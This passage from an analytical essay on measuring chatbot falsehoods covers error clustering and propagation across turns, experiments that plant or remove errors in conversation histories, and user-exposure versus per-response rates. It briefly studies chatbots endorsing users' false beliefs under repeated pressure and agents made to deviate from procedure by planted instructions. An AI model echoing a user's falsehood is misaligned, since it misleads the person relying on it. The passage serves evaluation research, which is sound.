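The *beta-binomial* model quantifies this dependence. It assumes that each session has its own error rate and that errors within the session occur independently at that rate. The rates follow a beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1 and whose shape is set by two numbers, α and β. The average error rate is α / (α + β), and the correlation between errors in any two responses in the same session is 1 / (α + β + 1). For example, an average of 1% and a correlation of 0.1 give α = 0.09 and β = 8.91. Most sessions then have an error rate very close to zero, and a few have a high one.

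The chance that all ten responses are free of errors is

(8.91 / 9) × (9.91 / 10) × … × (17.91 / 18) = 93.2%

so about 6.8% of sessions contain an error. The mean number of errors per session is still 0.10, because the average rate has not changed. The errors are packed into fewer sessions, with about 1.5 in each exposed session compared with 1.05 under independence.

If 1% of responses contain an error, a correlation of 0.3 between errors in the same session lowers the share of ten-turn sessions with at least one error to 4.2%. At a correlation of 1, every session is either entirely right or entirely wrong, so the share is 1%. OpenAI reported major errors in 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking responses. At that rate, a correlation of 0.1 would lower the share of ten-turn sessions with at least one major error to 29%, from 39% if errors were independent.

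The correlation alone doesn't settle the answer. Suppose 9.2% of sessions have an error rate of 10.9% and the rest never contain an error. The average is again 1% and the correlation is again 0.1, but the share is 6.3%. A certifier with enough real sessions should therefore count the exposed ones directly instead of calculating the share from a model. (Clustering also affects how many sessions the certifier needs.)

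Clustering can make a system look as if it improves during a session when it hasn't. In the beta-binomial example, among sessions with no error so far, the chance of an error falls from 1% at the first turn to 0.5% at the tenth. This happens because the hard sessions have mostly had their first error by then, so the sessions still without one are mostly easy ones.

### Propagation

Now suppose all sessions are equally hard, and each response has a 1% chance of being an error until the first error occurs and a 20% chance after that. The share of ten-turn sessions with an error is still 9.6%, because a session becomes exposed at its first error, and until then the chance of an error is the same as in the independent case.

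The mean number of errors per session does change. On average, 0.44 turns per session come after a first error, and 20% of those contain another, which adds about 0.09 errors to the 0.096 first errors. The mean is then about 0.18, nearly twice what it was before. If every response after the first error were also wrong, the mean would be 0.53, but the share of sessions with an error would still be 9.6%.

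Correction has the opposite effect. Suppose that before each new turn there is a 50% chance that someone has corrected the earlier error, returning the error rate to 1%. The mean then falls from 0.18 to 0.12.

| Ten-turn sessions | Share with an error | Errors per session | Errors per exposed session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors at 1% | 9.6% | 0.10 | 1.05 |
| Clustering, average 1%, correlation 0.1 | 6.8% | 0.10 | 1.5 |
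| Propagation, 1% and then 20% | 9.6% | 0.18 | 1.9 |
| The same propagation with correction | 9.6% | 0.12 | 1.2 |

The session exposure share does not change when a first error leads to more errors, or when a system stops that from happening. To capture compounding, a certificate needs a count, such as the expected number of errors per session, or a duration, such as the number of turns from a falsehood until it is corrected or the session ends. If the chatbot gives the wrong notice period at turn 3 and corrects it at turn 8, the duration is five turns.

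A certifier who wants to see how far an error spreads across turns has to count every repeat of the same false claim, since each repeat gives the tenant another chance to act on it.

The rule about the share has an exception when a certifier splits a thread into sessions at long pauses. The false answer the chatbot gave the tenant on Monday is still in its context when she resumes the thread on Thursday. If the error carries over into Thursday's answers, that session is exposed too, and the share goes up. The same could happen across separate threads if a chatbot remembers earlier conversations.

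Propagation also makes calculations from the per-response rate inaccurate. In the example, 1.8% of responses are errors. A certifier who put 1.8% into the independence formula would get a session exposure share of 17%, but the true figure is 9.6%.

Measuring how long an error lasts requires finding the turn where it began, which may be difficult even for people. Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026), in *DIALFORK*, studied the related problem of conversational agents that depart from their set procedure, for instance by confirming a viewing before asking which flat the customer wants to see. They replayed simulated dialogues up to a chosen turn and then gave the agent an instruction that made it deviate. Human annotators placed the start of the deviation within one turn of the true position in 77% of cases. Simple automatic detectors were off by about two turns on average and raised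 false alarms on 12% to 16% of normal dialogues.

These deviations need not involve any false statement, so the figures are only weak evidence of how well a judge could locate a first falsehood. They also don't show whether one error leads to another, because the planted instruction stays in force until the end of the dialogue and is a common cause of all the later errors.

### Error rates that rise or fall by turn

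The obvious test for propagation is whether errors become more frequent later in a session. Fan, Delsad and colleagues tested this in *HALLUHARD* (February 2026) with leading models from late 2025. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. After the tested model answers, another language model playing the user reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question. It does this twice, so each conversation has three turns.

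Outside coding, the tested model is instructed to cite a source for its factual claims. A language model extracts the claims, and a judging system searches the web for each source and reads the full text where it can. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't support what the tested model attributed to it. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each non-coding domain and sampled five claims from each response. In coding, the judge reads whole responses and marks any that use a nonexistent package, import or function.

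Even the best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had an average hallucination rate of 30%, compared with 60% without web search. The benchmark is deliberately hard, and an unsupported citation is not always a consequential falsehood, so these figures don't describe everyday use. The judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, but this check covered only ten responses with about 120 claims.

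Hallucination rates rose over the three turns for legal cases, research questions and medical guidelines. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models building on their own earlier mistakes. As evidence, they counted how many of the incorrect references in the first turn reappeared later, using the research questions:

| Model | Incorrect references in the first turn | Repeated later | Share repeated |
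|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 331 | 21 | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

This suggests that errors propagate across turns, but does not establish it. A model that misremembers a paper's authors could give the same wrong reference twice without being influenced by its earlier answer, and might give it in a new conversation too. Most of the incorrect references did not reappear, so repetition can explain only some of the later errors.

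The follow-up questions may also have been harder than the opening ones. In the legal domain, the simulated user was instructed to ask something "specific and focused" on precedents, cases or principles. Specific questions require the kind of obscure detail the models were worst at. Error rates could then rise from turn to turn even if every answer were independent of the one before.

In coding, the rate fell over the three turns. Fan and colleagues observed that these conversations often began with a broad request to build something and then narrowed to fixing a function or handling an unusual case. Narrower tasks give a model fewer opportunities to invent code. Scoring by whole response may also have contributed, since the judge marked a response as wrong for a single invented function, and a short fix contains fewer function calls than a complete program.

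Narrowing and propagation can also cancel out. Suppose that easier questions cut the error rate from 2% at the first turn to 1% at the fifth in sessions with no earlier error, but that the fifth-turn rate is 20% in sessions with an earlier error. If 5% of sessions contain an error before the fifth turn, the overall rate at that turn is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 2%, the same as at the first turn even though both effects are strong.

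HalluHard reports the share of claims or responses that failed its check, not the share of sessions with a failure. With web search, about 30% of the claims that Opus 4.5 made on research questions failed. If the judge sampled 15 claims from each three-turn session, the share of sessions with at least one failed claim could be from 30% to 100%, depending on how the failures were spread across sessions. Fan and colleagues could calculate the true share by grouping their existing verdicts by session.

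Looking at individual sessions instead of averages still doesn't show whether one error causes another. In the beta-binomial example, a session with an error at the first turn has a 10.9% chance of another at the second, compared with 0.9% for a session with no first-turn error. The chances differ because an error at the first turn is a sign that the session is hard, not because that error leads to the next.

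A system with real propagation could produce exactly the same logs. Suppose that all sessions start equal and that, after n responses with k errors, the chance that the next response is an error is (0.09 + k) / (9 + n). Each error then directly raises the chance of the next, as in George Pólya's urn model. Every pattern of right and wrong answers is as likely under this rule as under the clustering model, so a certifier could never determine from more data of the same kind which of the two had generated it.

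The same problem affects Pendyala's *Temporal Instability Phases Precede and Predict Reasoning Error in Generative Pre-Trained Transformers*. Pendyala sorted turns from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 conversations into low-, middle- and high-risk states, using signs such as weak justification or incomplete answers. High-risk states tended to last several turns, and on the main dataset a failure was up to 2.8 times as likely after a high-risk turn as after a low-risk one. The risk score also rose within conversations before failures, so fixed differences in difficulty between conversations can't fully explain the pattern. But users may ask harder questions as a conversation continues, and Pendyala acknowledges that the study does not identify a cause.

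### Correcting an earlier error and rerunning the turn

Separating propagation from clustering requires an experiment on the conversation itself. The certifier can change what the system said earlier and see whether its later answers change:

1. Find sessions in which the judge marked an early response as false, and pick a later turn in each.
2. Copy the conversation up to that turn and replace the false statement with a true one, keeping the length and style as similar as possible.
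3. Have the system answer the later turn many times from the original history and many times from the corrected one.
4. Compare the two error rates.

Suppose the later response is wrong 20% of the time with the original history, and comparable turns in sessions with no early error are wrong 1% of the time. If correcting the early error lowers the rate to 1%, propagation explains the whole difference. If the rate stays at 20%, clustering explains it, because the questions are just as hard as before. If the rate falls to 8%, propagation accounts for 12 percentage points and clustering for the other 7.

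Step 3 includes the original history because language models don't always give the same answer twice. If the certifier selects cases where the later answer was wrong and reruns only the corrected version, some answers will be right by chance, and the certifier will wrongly attribute them to the correction.

The user's messages are a bigger complication because they can repeat the chatbot's errors. After the chatbot wrongly tells the tenant that her notice period is one month, she may write, "Since I only have to give a month, when should I book the van?" If the certifier corrects only the chatbot's answer, the falsehood remains in her question. The certifier can rewrite her question too, but then has to guess what she would have said.

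### Experiments that plant or remove errors

Researchers first demonstrated a version of error propagation within single answers. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a number was prime. The models usually committed to an answer in the first word and then justified it. GPT-4, for example, wrongly said that 9677 was not prime and gave 13 × 745 as its factors. When Zhang and colleagues asked about such claims in a new session, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims as wrong and GPT-4 87%.

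Asking in a new session removes the earlier mistake from the context, so this is an early test similar to the corrected-history test. It shows that the models could identify many of these claims as false but made them anyway, apparently to stay consistent with what they had just said. But the claims all came within one response, so the per-response falsehood rate and the session exposure share would each count that response once, however many false claims it contained.

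Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect across turns in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn the model received one or more words and had to add their numbers to a running total. Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varying the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

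With a fully correct history, the largest models were almost perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy fell as the number of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its history contains its own earlier ones. Clustering cannot explain the result, because the experimenters controlled the errors in the history and kept the task the same.

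Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. They therefore measured only new mistakes, not inherited ones. A truthfulness judge would have to count both. If the chatbot tells the tenant to send her letter by 31 May because it is using the wrong notice period of one month, its advice is false even though its arithmetic is correct.

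The effect disappeared in the Qwen3 models when they reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This is encouraging because many current systems reason this way, but the task was adding numbers from a list, which is very different from answering questions about a lease. HalluHard found that with reasoning turned on, a smaller share of incorrect references reappeared for GPT-5.2 but a larger share for GPT-5. Those comparisons use only 16 to 34 repeated references per model, so neither difference is strong evidence.

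*KnowMT-Bench* comes closer to the claims that a certificate would cover. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 801 questions on medicine, finance and law and wrote one to four lead-in questions for each. The model answers all of them in order, so its own earlier answers form the conversation history, but the benchmark scores only the final answer. The scoring compares individual statements in that answer with a reference answer and measures how much the model gets right and how much it contradicts the reference. Most of the models did worse on the final question after a conversation than when they answered it alone.

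Chen and colleagues then took 85 questions that GPT-4o answered well on its own and varied only the content of the turn before, which contained true but irrelevant information, an irrelevant error or an error related to the final question. Performance got worse in that order, with by far the largest drop after related errors. This is good evidence that a false statement can cause later false statements on factual topics, at least in GPT-4o, which is now an old model. It doesn't show how often this happens in normal use, since the researchers supplied the errors.

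For the opposite test, they took 100 finance questions and replaced all the earlier answers from a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, with accurate human-written ones. The model's final answers contained more correct facts and fewer contradictions than with its own history. This is roughly the corrected-history test, but the model also did better than when it answered the final question with no history, so the accurate answers must have supplied useful information as well as removing mistakes. To isolate propagation, the experimenters would need to correct only the false statements and leave the rest of each answer unchanged.

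Conversation length had no clear effect on contradictions, which supports the view that the content of the history matters more. Chen and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.25 between the hallucination scores of earlier answers and the final answer. This suggests that the correlation of 0.1 in the clustering example is not extreme, although a correlation between scores over several answers isn't the same as one between two right-or-wrong responses. The 0.25 correlation comes from ordinary conversations with no planted errors, so it could reflect clustering, propagation or both.

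Having the model look up sources is one practical remedy. Searching at every turn lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's contradiction score in conversations from 3.8% to 2.0%. Chen and colleagues credit this partly to a cleaner conversation history, but searching only before the final answer lowered the score to 2.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from having good information for the final question.

### Whether systems recover

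How long an error lasts depends on whether the system can recover from it. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and their colleagues (2025) compared giving 15 models a complete instruction at once with revealing it piece by piece over several turns. Performance fell by an average of 39% across six kinds of task when the instruction came in pieces. They concluded that models that go wrong in a conversation do not recover.

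These tasks included writing code and summarising documents, so the drop is a fall in task performance, not a rise in falsehoods. Researchers also disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the drop occurs because models misunderstand what users want when instructions are incomplete, not because they lack ability. On this view, some of the drop would occur even if the model had said nothing wrong earlier.

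Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested how much a model's earlier responses affect its final answer. They used the same kind of piecemeal conversations with five models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier response with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

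This small average combines large effects in both directions. On tasks with a right-or-wrong result, removing the earlier responses turned 51% of failures into successes and 15% of successes into failures. Scores rose by 0.22 on tasks that required function calls and fell by 0.13 on coding, where earlier responses presumably contained useful work. In a smaller sample, filler text of the same length as the original responses had almost the same effect as the single word, so a shorter history doesn't explain the result.

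Li and colleagues also replaced one response at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when given the complete instruction. In 64% of these conversations, at least one of the replacements improved the final score. The influential responses were no more likely to be near the end, so a certifier who checked only the turn before an error would miss many possible causes.

Both results probably overstate how many failures the earlier responses caused. Some failures would have become successes by chance if the original conversations had been rerun unchanged, but Li and colleagues compared the new scores only with the original ones. When they repeated 60 of the most influential replacements with the models' randomness setting at zero, only 72% gave the same kind of result in all three runs.

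The experiment also removed everything the model had said, true or false, so it measures the effect of the whole history rather than the effect of the errors alone. Still, it is the closest existing template for a large-scale corrected-history test. A certifier could apply the same procedure to real sessions but replace only the false statements, then have a judge check the later answers for falsehoods.

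Together, the experiments are good evidence that errors can propagate, but they do not give a rate that a certifier could use in the worked example. The example's 20% chance of a further error and 50% chance of correction are both assumptions. The 50% figure is probably too high for conversations where the system corrects an error only after the user objects, since users questioned or disputed fewer than a third of the answers that Biswas and Lin studied.

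### False beliefs that the user brings

A user's false belief can produce a run of errors even if the system made no initial mistake. Suppose the tenant is convinced her notice period is one month and mentions it in every message. If the chatbot has a 5% chance of endorsing the claim each time, it has a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten turns.

If 10% of sessions involve a user like this and the rest have the usual 1% error rate, 12.6% of all sessions contain an error, compared with 9.6% if no user applies such pressure. A test with simulated users who never push a false belief would miss the difference.

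When a user presses a false belief and the chatbot agrees, the errors look like clustering in a log because they are concentrated among certain users. But the errors can propagate if the chatbot's agreement makes the user more confident and the user then pushes harder. Correcting the chatbot's earlier answer would remove only part of the cause, since the user's messages would still contain the false belief. To measure the effect of the user's pressure, a certifier could rerun the conversation with the belief removed from the user's messages and the questions otherwise unchanged.

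*Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*, a small pilot by Liu, Zheng and colleagues for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested whether reminders could reduce this kind of agreement. Nine artificial users with different personas each had a 12-turn conversation under each of three conditions, for a total of 27 conversations. The system received periodic prompts to ground its answers in one condition, a single safety instruction in another, and neither in the third. Two language models then scored each whole conversation from −1 to 4 for how far the system had endorsed unsupported beliefs.

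Periodic grounding lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). The pilot found no detectable difference between periodic grounding and the single instruction. If repeated agreement built up steadily over the conversation, repeated reminders might work better than one at the start, but nine personas are too few to rule out a modest difference.

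The scores are also weak evidence because no real people took part, and the judges were language models that may have recognised the conditions from the style of the replies. A simple classifier identified the condition from the system's text 56% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing. Because the judges scored each conversation as a whole, the results don't show when the system first endorsed a false belief or whether doing so made it more likely to endorse another.

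## The share of users exposed over a period

The user exposure share is the share of users who encounter at least one consequential falsehood within a stated period. It groups each user's sessions and counts the user once. For example, if a chatbot gives a tenant the wrong notice period for her lease on Monday, she counts as exposed even if her Thursday session is flawless, because the second session doesn't undo the error.

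Suppose user u receives N_u responses in the period, and each has a probability p_u of containing a consequential falsehood. If those errors are independent of one another, her chance of exposure is 1 − (1 − p_u)^(N_u). The user exposure share is the average of this chance over all U users:

(1 / U) × Σ [1 − (1 − p_u)^(N_u)]

The formula allows users to differ in how much they use the system and in how often it gets their questions wrong. Like the session formula, it overestimates exposure if errors cluster. Counting the exposed users directly avoids this problem if the records show which sessions belong to the same person.

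### Three rates from one population

Suppose 100 people use a chatbot for a month. Ninety are light users who get 10 responses each, of which 2% are false on average. The other ten get 410 responses each, of which 0.2% are false on average, perhaps because they have learned which questions the chatbot answers accurately.

| | Light users | Heavy users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 90 | 10 | 100 |
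| Responses | 900 | 4,100 | 5,000 |
| Expected false responses | 18 | 8.2 | 26.2 |
| Chance that a user is exposed | 18% | 56% | 22% |

The *pooled rate*, or per-response falsehood rate, is the share of the system's responses that are false. Here it is 26.2 in 5,000, or 0.52%. The heavy users receive 82% of the responses, so the pooled rate mostly reflects their experience, which makes this system look better than it is.

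The *average of users' own rates* is 1.8%. It measures how often the system is wrong for the average user. Every user has the same weight, so the ninety light users largely determine the result.

The user exposure share, the fraction of users who received at least one falsehood during the period, is 22%. The heavy users get much more accurate answers than the light users, but they are three times as likely to be exposed because they ask many more questions. A system whose customers rarely use it will do well on this measure.

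The three rates also react differently when something changes:

| Change | Pooled rate | Average of users' rates | Users exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52% | 1.8% | 22% |
| Light users' error rate halves | 0.34% | 0.9% | 14% |
| Heavy users' error rate halves | 0.44% | 1.8% | 20% |
| Heavy users ask twice as many questions | 0.38% | 1.8% | 25% |

In the last row, the chatbot is exactly as accurate for each person as before, but the pooled rate falls by more than a quarter and more people encounter a falsehood. A developer who published only the pooled rate could present the drop as progress.

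The same problem arises in trials that assign whole hospitals or schools, called *clusters*, to a treatment. If the treatment works better in small hospitals than in large ones, its average effect per patient differs from its average effect per hospital. Statisticians call this *informative cluster size*, because the size of a cluster helps predict the outcome. In the chatbot example, each user is a cluster of responses.

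The pooled rate exactly equals the average of users' own error rates plus the covariance of N_u (a user's number of responses) and p_u (that user's error rate) divided by the mean of N_u. Here the covariance is −0.648 and the mean is 50 responses, so the pooled rate is 1.3 percentage points lower than the average of users' own rates. If use and error rate were uncorrelated, the two would be equal.

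The average falsehood rate per response and the average per user are different quantities, and the choice of statistical model can obscure which one is being estimated. Mixed-effects models, a common tool for grouped data, often give users with many responses more weight than users with few, but less than in proportion to their number of responses. If users' falsehood rates are related to how many responses they receive (informative cluster size), such a model may estimate neither average.

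### Why the share needs a period

For anyone whose error rate is above zero, (1 − p_u)^(N_u) shrinks towards zero as the responses accumulate. The user exposure share therefore approaches 100% for any imperfect system that people keep using. If the 100 users repeat the same month again and again, the figures develop like this:

| Period | At least one falsehood | Three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 22% | 0.6% |
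| 3 months | 50% | 6% |
| 12 months | 92% | 49% |
| 24 months | 99% | 87% |

The pooled rate is 0.52% in every row, but the share of users exposed depends on the period. The figure "22% of users" can't be interpreted without knowing that it covers a month, and a developer who preferred a smaller number could publish the weekly share instead.

Long periods also make it hard to tell good systems from bad ones. If a rival chatbot made half as many errors for every user, the share of its users exposed after one month would be 12% instead of 22%, a difference that a buyer would notice. After two years, the shares would be 92% and 99%. A month seems a reasonable default for a chatbot that people use every week. Tax software would need a period that includes the filing season.

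The certifier can also set a higher threshold, for example by counting only users who encounter three or more falsehoods. This suits a product whose users can tolerate occasional mistakes but not repeated ones. As the table shows, the share of users counted still approaches 100%, but more slowly, so the certificate must still specify a period. A higher threshold also makes heavy users a larger part of the count. They make up about 87% of the 0.6% of users counted over one month, although the answers they receive are ten times as accurate.

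The certificate also needs a definition of "user". If the company had another 100 registered customers who never opened the chatbot that month, including them would cut the share from 22% to 11%. Counting only people who received at least one response avoids this.

### Where exposure begins

A system *generates* a falsehood when it produces the text and *displays* it when the text appears on the user's screen. The user may then *read* it and may *believe* it. Some falsehoods don't reach the next step, so the share of users exposed can vary widely depending on which step the certifier counts.

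Most chatbots display everything they generate, but other products do not always. An agent may write a file that nobody opens. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results, show the rest of their text only when the user presses a button. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a test by the AI company Oumi in which software pressed this button. The test could therefore include sentences that a searcher who didn't press it would not have seen.

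Much of what a screen displays goes unread. Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues reconstructed people's Twitter feeds from the accounts they followed (*Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, 2019). In the last month of the campaign, the average person had 204 potential exposures to fake news sources. If people saw 5% of their feeds, an assumption based on earlier research, the average person had about 10 actual exposures.

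Similarly, a search engine can show a link that the user doesn't click, and *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* measured showing and clicking separately. People trying to reach an unreliable site through search engaged with such a site 92.6% of the time, compared with 0.3% in other popular searches.

Users don't always believe the falsehoods they read. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a 2026 New York Times story, describes how Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The AI Overview answered that there were no credible reports of his death. Directly below it, Punwasi saw a news article about the mystery surrounding Hogan's death, which gave him a reason to doubt the answer.

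For a certificate, exposure should begin when the falsehood appears on the screen without a further click. Server logs can usually show this, whereas finding out what people read would require monitoring them, and finding out what they believed would require asking them. This also fits the definition of a consequential falsehood. (Whether a falsehood should count for more when people act on it is a question about weights.)

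Counting every user who had a falsehood on their screen somewhat overstates the share who read one. If people read only 70% of the responses they receive, and are no more or less likely to read a false one, then 16% of users in the population of 100 read a falsehood within the month, compared with the 22% who had one on their screens.

### People reached and share of consumption

Researchers who study online misinformation have long counted both people and items, and the two counts can give very different impressions of the same data. In *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election*, Guess, Nyhan and Reifler combined a survey of Americans with records of the web pages respondents visited between 7 October and 14 November 2016. They estimated that 44.3% of American adults visited at least one article on an untrustworthy website, but that such articles made up an average of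 5.9% of what people read on hard-news topics.

The first figure is the share of users exposed over about five and a half weeks, and the second is a share of consumption. Someone could alarm the public by quoting only the first or reassure it by quoting only the second. The visits were also very unevenly spread, with 62% coming from the fifth of Americans with the most conservative news diets.

The measured share of people exposed depends heavily on which sites are counted as fake news. *New research on fake news consumption in 2016* (Nyhan, 2018), an earlier analysis of the same weeks, reported that about 1 in 4 Americans had visited a fake news website. The later study used a classification of sites by Grinberg and colleagues, which probably explains most of the rise to 44.3%. For a chatbot, the judge decides which answers count as false, so a stricter judge could raise the share of users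 exposed just as sharply.

Studies that cover shorter periods should find a smaller share of people exposed. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, fewer than 35% of 968 respondents visited an unreliable news site over two to three weeks. This is lower than 44.3%, as expected, but the sample and the list of sites also differed, so the length of the period may explain only part of the gap.

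The Twitter data contain all three rates from the worked example. Grinberg and colleagues followed 16,442 accounts of registered US voters from August to early December 2016. Fake news sources supplied 5.0% of all political links in the panel's feeds, which is the pooled rate. For the average person, the share was 1.18%. Between 67% and 78% of the people in each political group had at least one link from a fake news source in their feeds.

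Here the heavy users had the higher rates, the opposite of the chatbot example. A feed with ten times as many political links had, on average, twice the proportion of links from fake news sources. But most of the gap between 5.0% and 1.18% comes from a tiny number of accounts, which Grinberg and colleagues left out of the 1.18% figure. The 1% of accounts with the most political links in their feeds had 12% of all the links and 74% of those from fake news sources. Without them, the pooled rate is about 1.5%.

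Grinberg and colleagues think that many of these extreme accounts were partly automated. A chatbot certifier would have the same problem with customers who send thousands of requests through a script. These customers could dominate a pooled rate, but they would barely affect the share of users exposed, which counts each account once.

In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue that public debate exaggerates exposure because it leaves out denominators. In their best example, posts by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian influence operation, reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election. The press repeated this number widely but paid far less attention to an estimate that the posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their Facebook news feeds.

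They also criticise averages, because a small minority of people accounts for most of the exposure. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, a study of the same operation's accounts, found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures. It found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's attitudes or voting.

This is a serious argument against the user exposure share. If 126 million people can be "exposed" with so little sign of an effect, the measure may frighten people without informing them. But part of the argument depends on how persuasion works. Budak and colleagues point out that even a fleeting effect on opinion may require sustained repetition, and that competing messages weaken it. On that view, one post among 25,000 matters very little.

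A single wrong answer can harm a tenant who asks a chatbot about her notice period, and she may hear nothing that contradicts it. For falsehoods that can do damage in one response, the number of people reached is more relevant than the share of consumption, which could make a real risk look negligible. A chatbot that slightly misdescribes a politician in thousands of answers is closer to the case Budak and colleagues have in mind.

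The people exposed also differ, since much of the audience for untrustworthy websites sought them out, while few chatbot users want false answers.

### What platforms publish

Large platforms publish regular figures on harmful content, and they usually count views. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, defines *prevalence* as the estimated percentage of content views that were of rule-breaking content. A view, and therefore exposure, occurs when content appears on someone's screen. Reviewers label a random sample of views, with extra sampling in places where violations are more likely. The estimate excludes private messages.

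Meta measures violating content by views, on the stated assumption that its impact is proportional to the number of times people view it. For fake accounts, Meta assumes that impact is proportional to the number of active fakes, so it reports them as a percentage of monthly active accounts. This is a good model for a certificate because it ties the choice of unit to a claim about how the harm arises, which readers can then dispute.

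Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) says that an outside advisory group found prevalence a reasonable measure, and that Facebook uses it to understand how likely people are to see violating content. Prevalence alone can't determine that likelihood, because it also depends on how violations are distributed. Suppose 0.15% of views are of violating content and a person views 3,000 posts in a month. She would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one violating post if violations were spread evenly, but if they were concentrated in a few parts of the platform, most people might see none at the same prevalence.

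Published rates also depend on the judges. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the reported prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent increase to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which changed how they labelled samples. A certifier that retrained its judges between editions of a certificate could produce a similar jump even if the chatbot stayed the same.

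YouTube's equivalent is the *violative view rate*. Google's *Transparency Report* defines it as the estimated proportion of video views in a quarter that break YouTube's rules, not counting spam. YouTube (2021) put it at 0.16–0.18%, or 16 to 18 views in every 10,000, and said this was more than 70% lower than in the same quarter of 2017. The rate also depends on how strict the rules are. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, stricter rules on online gambling in early 2025 raised it slightly.

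When YouTube first published this rate, it did not disclose the total number of views. NZ Herald reported that the company preferred a percentage because it shows how significant the problem is relative to the whole platform. Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram* cites researchers who say that Meta's prevalence figures can mask the true amount of violating content. Publishing totals would address this criticism, but neither a total nor a percentage of views shows how many people saw the content.

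None of these rates measures falsehood, because most rule-breaking content is forbidden for other reasons. Researchers in the European Union have measured misinformation directly. A consortium of fact-checking and research organisations produced Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), and it also tracks the influence of repeat sources of misinformation and whether they earn money from it. PPC Land's *TikTok leads platforms in misinformation exposure* reports that the first measurement covered about 2.6 million posts with roughly 24 billion views on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain.

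TikTok had the highest rate, with misinformation in about 20% of posts, weighted by exposure, in the first measurement and about 25% in the second. These figures are more than a hundred times as high as Meta's and YouTube's, but their denominator is much narrower. It includes only posts on topics such as health, climate change, migration, the war in Ukraine and national politics, so the figures don't cover someone who watches only cooking videos. Weighting by exposure counts a post with a million views more than one with ten, but it doesn't show whether a million people saw the post or fewer people saw it repeatedly.

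### Users and messages at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the shares of both users and messages that show signs of a mental-health crisis or of emotional dependence on the chatbot. The signs come from what users write, so these are not error rates, but they show how much the share of users can differ from the share of messages in real chatbot traffic.

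| Possible signs of | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of users is three to seven times the share of messages. In the middle row, part of the difference comes from the definitions, because the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

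In the first row, the average number of messages with these signs per affected user equals the average number of messages per active user divided by seven. If active users sent an average of 21 messages a week, affected users would have sent an average of three with these signs. If a developer published both units for falsehoods, along with the average number of responses per user, readers could work out how concentrated the falsehoods were, which they couldn't do from either unit alone.

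The user figures each cover a single week. Assuming the same users stayed active for four weeks, the share who showed signs of psychosis or mania over that period could range from 0.07%, if the same people showed them every week, to 0.28%, if different people did each week. Nobody can calculate the monthly figure from the weekly one without following individuals over time.

OpenAI cautions that the conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can noticeably change the results. Small percentages can also represent large numbers of people. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied OpenAI's percentages to roughly 800 million weekly users and got about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania. This conversion is sound because the percentage already refers to users. Applying the 0.01% of messages to the number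 of users would wrongly have given 80,000.

### The hourly total for AI Overviews

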